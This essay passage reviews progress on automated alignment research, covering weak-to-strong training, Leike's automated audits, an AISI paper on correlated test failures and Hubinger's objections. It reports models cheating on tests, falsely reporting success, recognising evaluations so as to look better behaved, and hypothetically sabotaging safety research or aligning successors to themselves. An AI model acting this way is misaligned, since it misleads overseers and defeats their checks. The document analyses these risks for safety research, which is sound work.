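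No published experiment appears to have met this milestone. Ye and colleagues had small models supervise larger ones on general instructions. Repairing the training examples helped, but even the larger models were small open ones, and the results fell well short of strong alignment. Anthropic tried one weak-to-strong method on Claude Sonnet 4, with no clear gain. The experiment with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 came closer, because an AI designed the training data and the result approached the released model. But the supervisor was almost as capable as the model it was aligning, whereas GPT-3 was far weaker than GPT-4.

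GPT-4 is now obsolete, so researchers would have to restate the milestone for current models. The broader condition has no date, and no one can observe that something never happens. Three years on, weak-to-strong training has mainly been used in practice as a test problem for automated researchers, because the performance gap recovered gives them a number to improve. That use helps research but does not align a product, which counts mildly against the approach. Burns and colleagues would not have accepted success in aligning a product as proof for the approach either. They wrote that usefulness today is not sufficient, and that researchers often pursue it at the expense of methods that would scale.

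### Leike's assessment and the fuzzy tasks

Leike reviewed the state of the plan in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). In early 2025, models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning had deceived people and cheated on tests so often that he wrote a worried memo to colleagues. By the end of the year, newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google behaved much better. His main measure is an automated audit, in which one AI tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and a second AI judges the exchange. He calls this very imperfect but the best measure available. Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, so the audits could make them look better behaved than they are. When Anthropic removed training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 especially prone to recognizing tests, it did so less often and also misbehaved less.

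Leike was more optimistic than ever but described the work so far as alignment "on easy mode", since people can still understand what models do. Aligning models that people can no longer understand remains unsolved. He also reported a setback in scalable oversight. His team had spent a good part of 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success, and had made little progress. The team does not know why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has correct labels don't benefit from reasoning.

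Alignment research is such a task, but Leike did not think this would stop the plan. Researchers can already measure progress in several areas, including weak-to-strong training. In others, models could try many ideas and repeat the most interesting results to confirm them, which would make up for poor judgment about what to try. His team spends very little time on such judgments, so automating the engineering alone would let people get much more done. In his view, people only need to build a model that they can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research.

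A commenter objected that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would make the same ones. The commenter added that judgment can't be checked separately, because even writing code involves dozens of small decisions about what to plot and which results look interesting.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, published four months later by a team at the UK AI Security Institute that includes Irving, develops the same worry. If five safety tests would each miss a dangerous model 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases (0.2^5). But if all five rely on the model not recognizing a test, and there is a 5 percent chance that it does, the chance that all five miss it is at least one in 20. The overall assessment can therefore be far too confident even if each test is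 sound.

The paper argues that mistakes in research done by AI may also be harder to catch than human mistakes. Training rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain are mostly those reviewers miss. An agent may also make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a file a name that lets the model under test tell it is being tested. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. These errors were fairly easy to spot, but the paper predicts that more difficult tasks will produce errors that are harder to spot.

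The paper also names a new failure condition for older methods: debate and recursive reward modeling may not work for automated alignment research, because neither has a good way of combining pieces of evidence that share the same weaknesses. Nobody has yet tested this condition. Irving, who helped invent debate, is still adding to the list of failure conditions he began in 2018.

### Hubinger's objections and the replies

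Hubinger supports using automated researchers and calls it a very good plan, but he doesn't think people can leave the hard problems to them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he gives four reasons:

- Automation will be gradual, so people will probably still be doing much of the work when the hard problems arrive.
- Aligning the automated researcher may itself require solving some of those problems.
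- People who have not worked on the hard problems can't tell whether an automated researcher is making progress on them.
- A race between developers may leave too little time at the end.

He argues that the good behavior of current models is weak evidence about the hard cases. No one has yet needed to oversee a system smarter than its supervisors, and the misaligned models that researchers have found were easy to detect, partly because their bad intentions appeared in their visible reasoning. Among other things, he wants more research on scalable oversight that works without known answers, and on reading models' internal processes.

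Garriga-Alonso, who left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, wrote the most detailed reply. He thinks developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, because no single new model will be able to take over the world. He also thinks an aligned model can help align a slightly smarter one, and so on. As evidence, he cited the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people and an AI assistant together did better than either alone.

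The experiment can't support so strong a conclusion, as Bowman and colleagues' own caution about high-stakes use suggests. Another reader pointed out that people and models had complementary skills in 2022, so a team would naturally do better than either alone. That advantage could disappear once a model is better at everything.

Hubinger agreed that a single model was unlikely to seize power directly. He worried that a misaligned model could sabotage safety research and align its successor to itself instead of to people. He also argued that capabilities grow exponentially, so each new model is further ahead of the last and the steps get harder. A reader who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index disputed this, noting that the index had risen in a straight line. A year later, METR used an internal version of the same index to measure Anthropic's progress and found that the pace had roughly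 doubled. That weakens the reader's objection, but it does not show that the gap between successive models has grown, because companies also release models more often.

### The deadline

Under its own definition of success, the plan had to convince the machine learning and safety community by July 2027. Some researchers are nearly convinced. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, Transformer reports. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, said basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but that much would break down once models were "qualitatively very superhuman".

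Leike and Hubinger agree with Greenblatt that the hardest part has not been tested, and Leike writes that the problem of aligning superintelligence is unsolved "to this day". Seven months before the deadline, the first half of the plan is well advanced, because AI systems do much of the routine work of alignment research and have made real progress on problems whose solutions can be scored. The second half, in which AI systems solve the remaining problems, has barely begun. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's commitment but could not see how the plan would make the hard parts of the problem easier. Results from the automated researchers of 2026 have not yet resolved that objection, because Anthropic has tried them only on the parts that people know how to measure.
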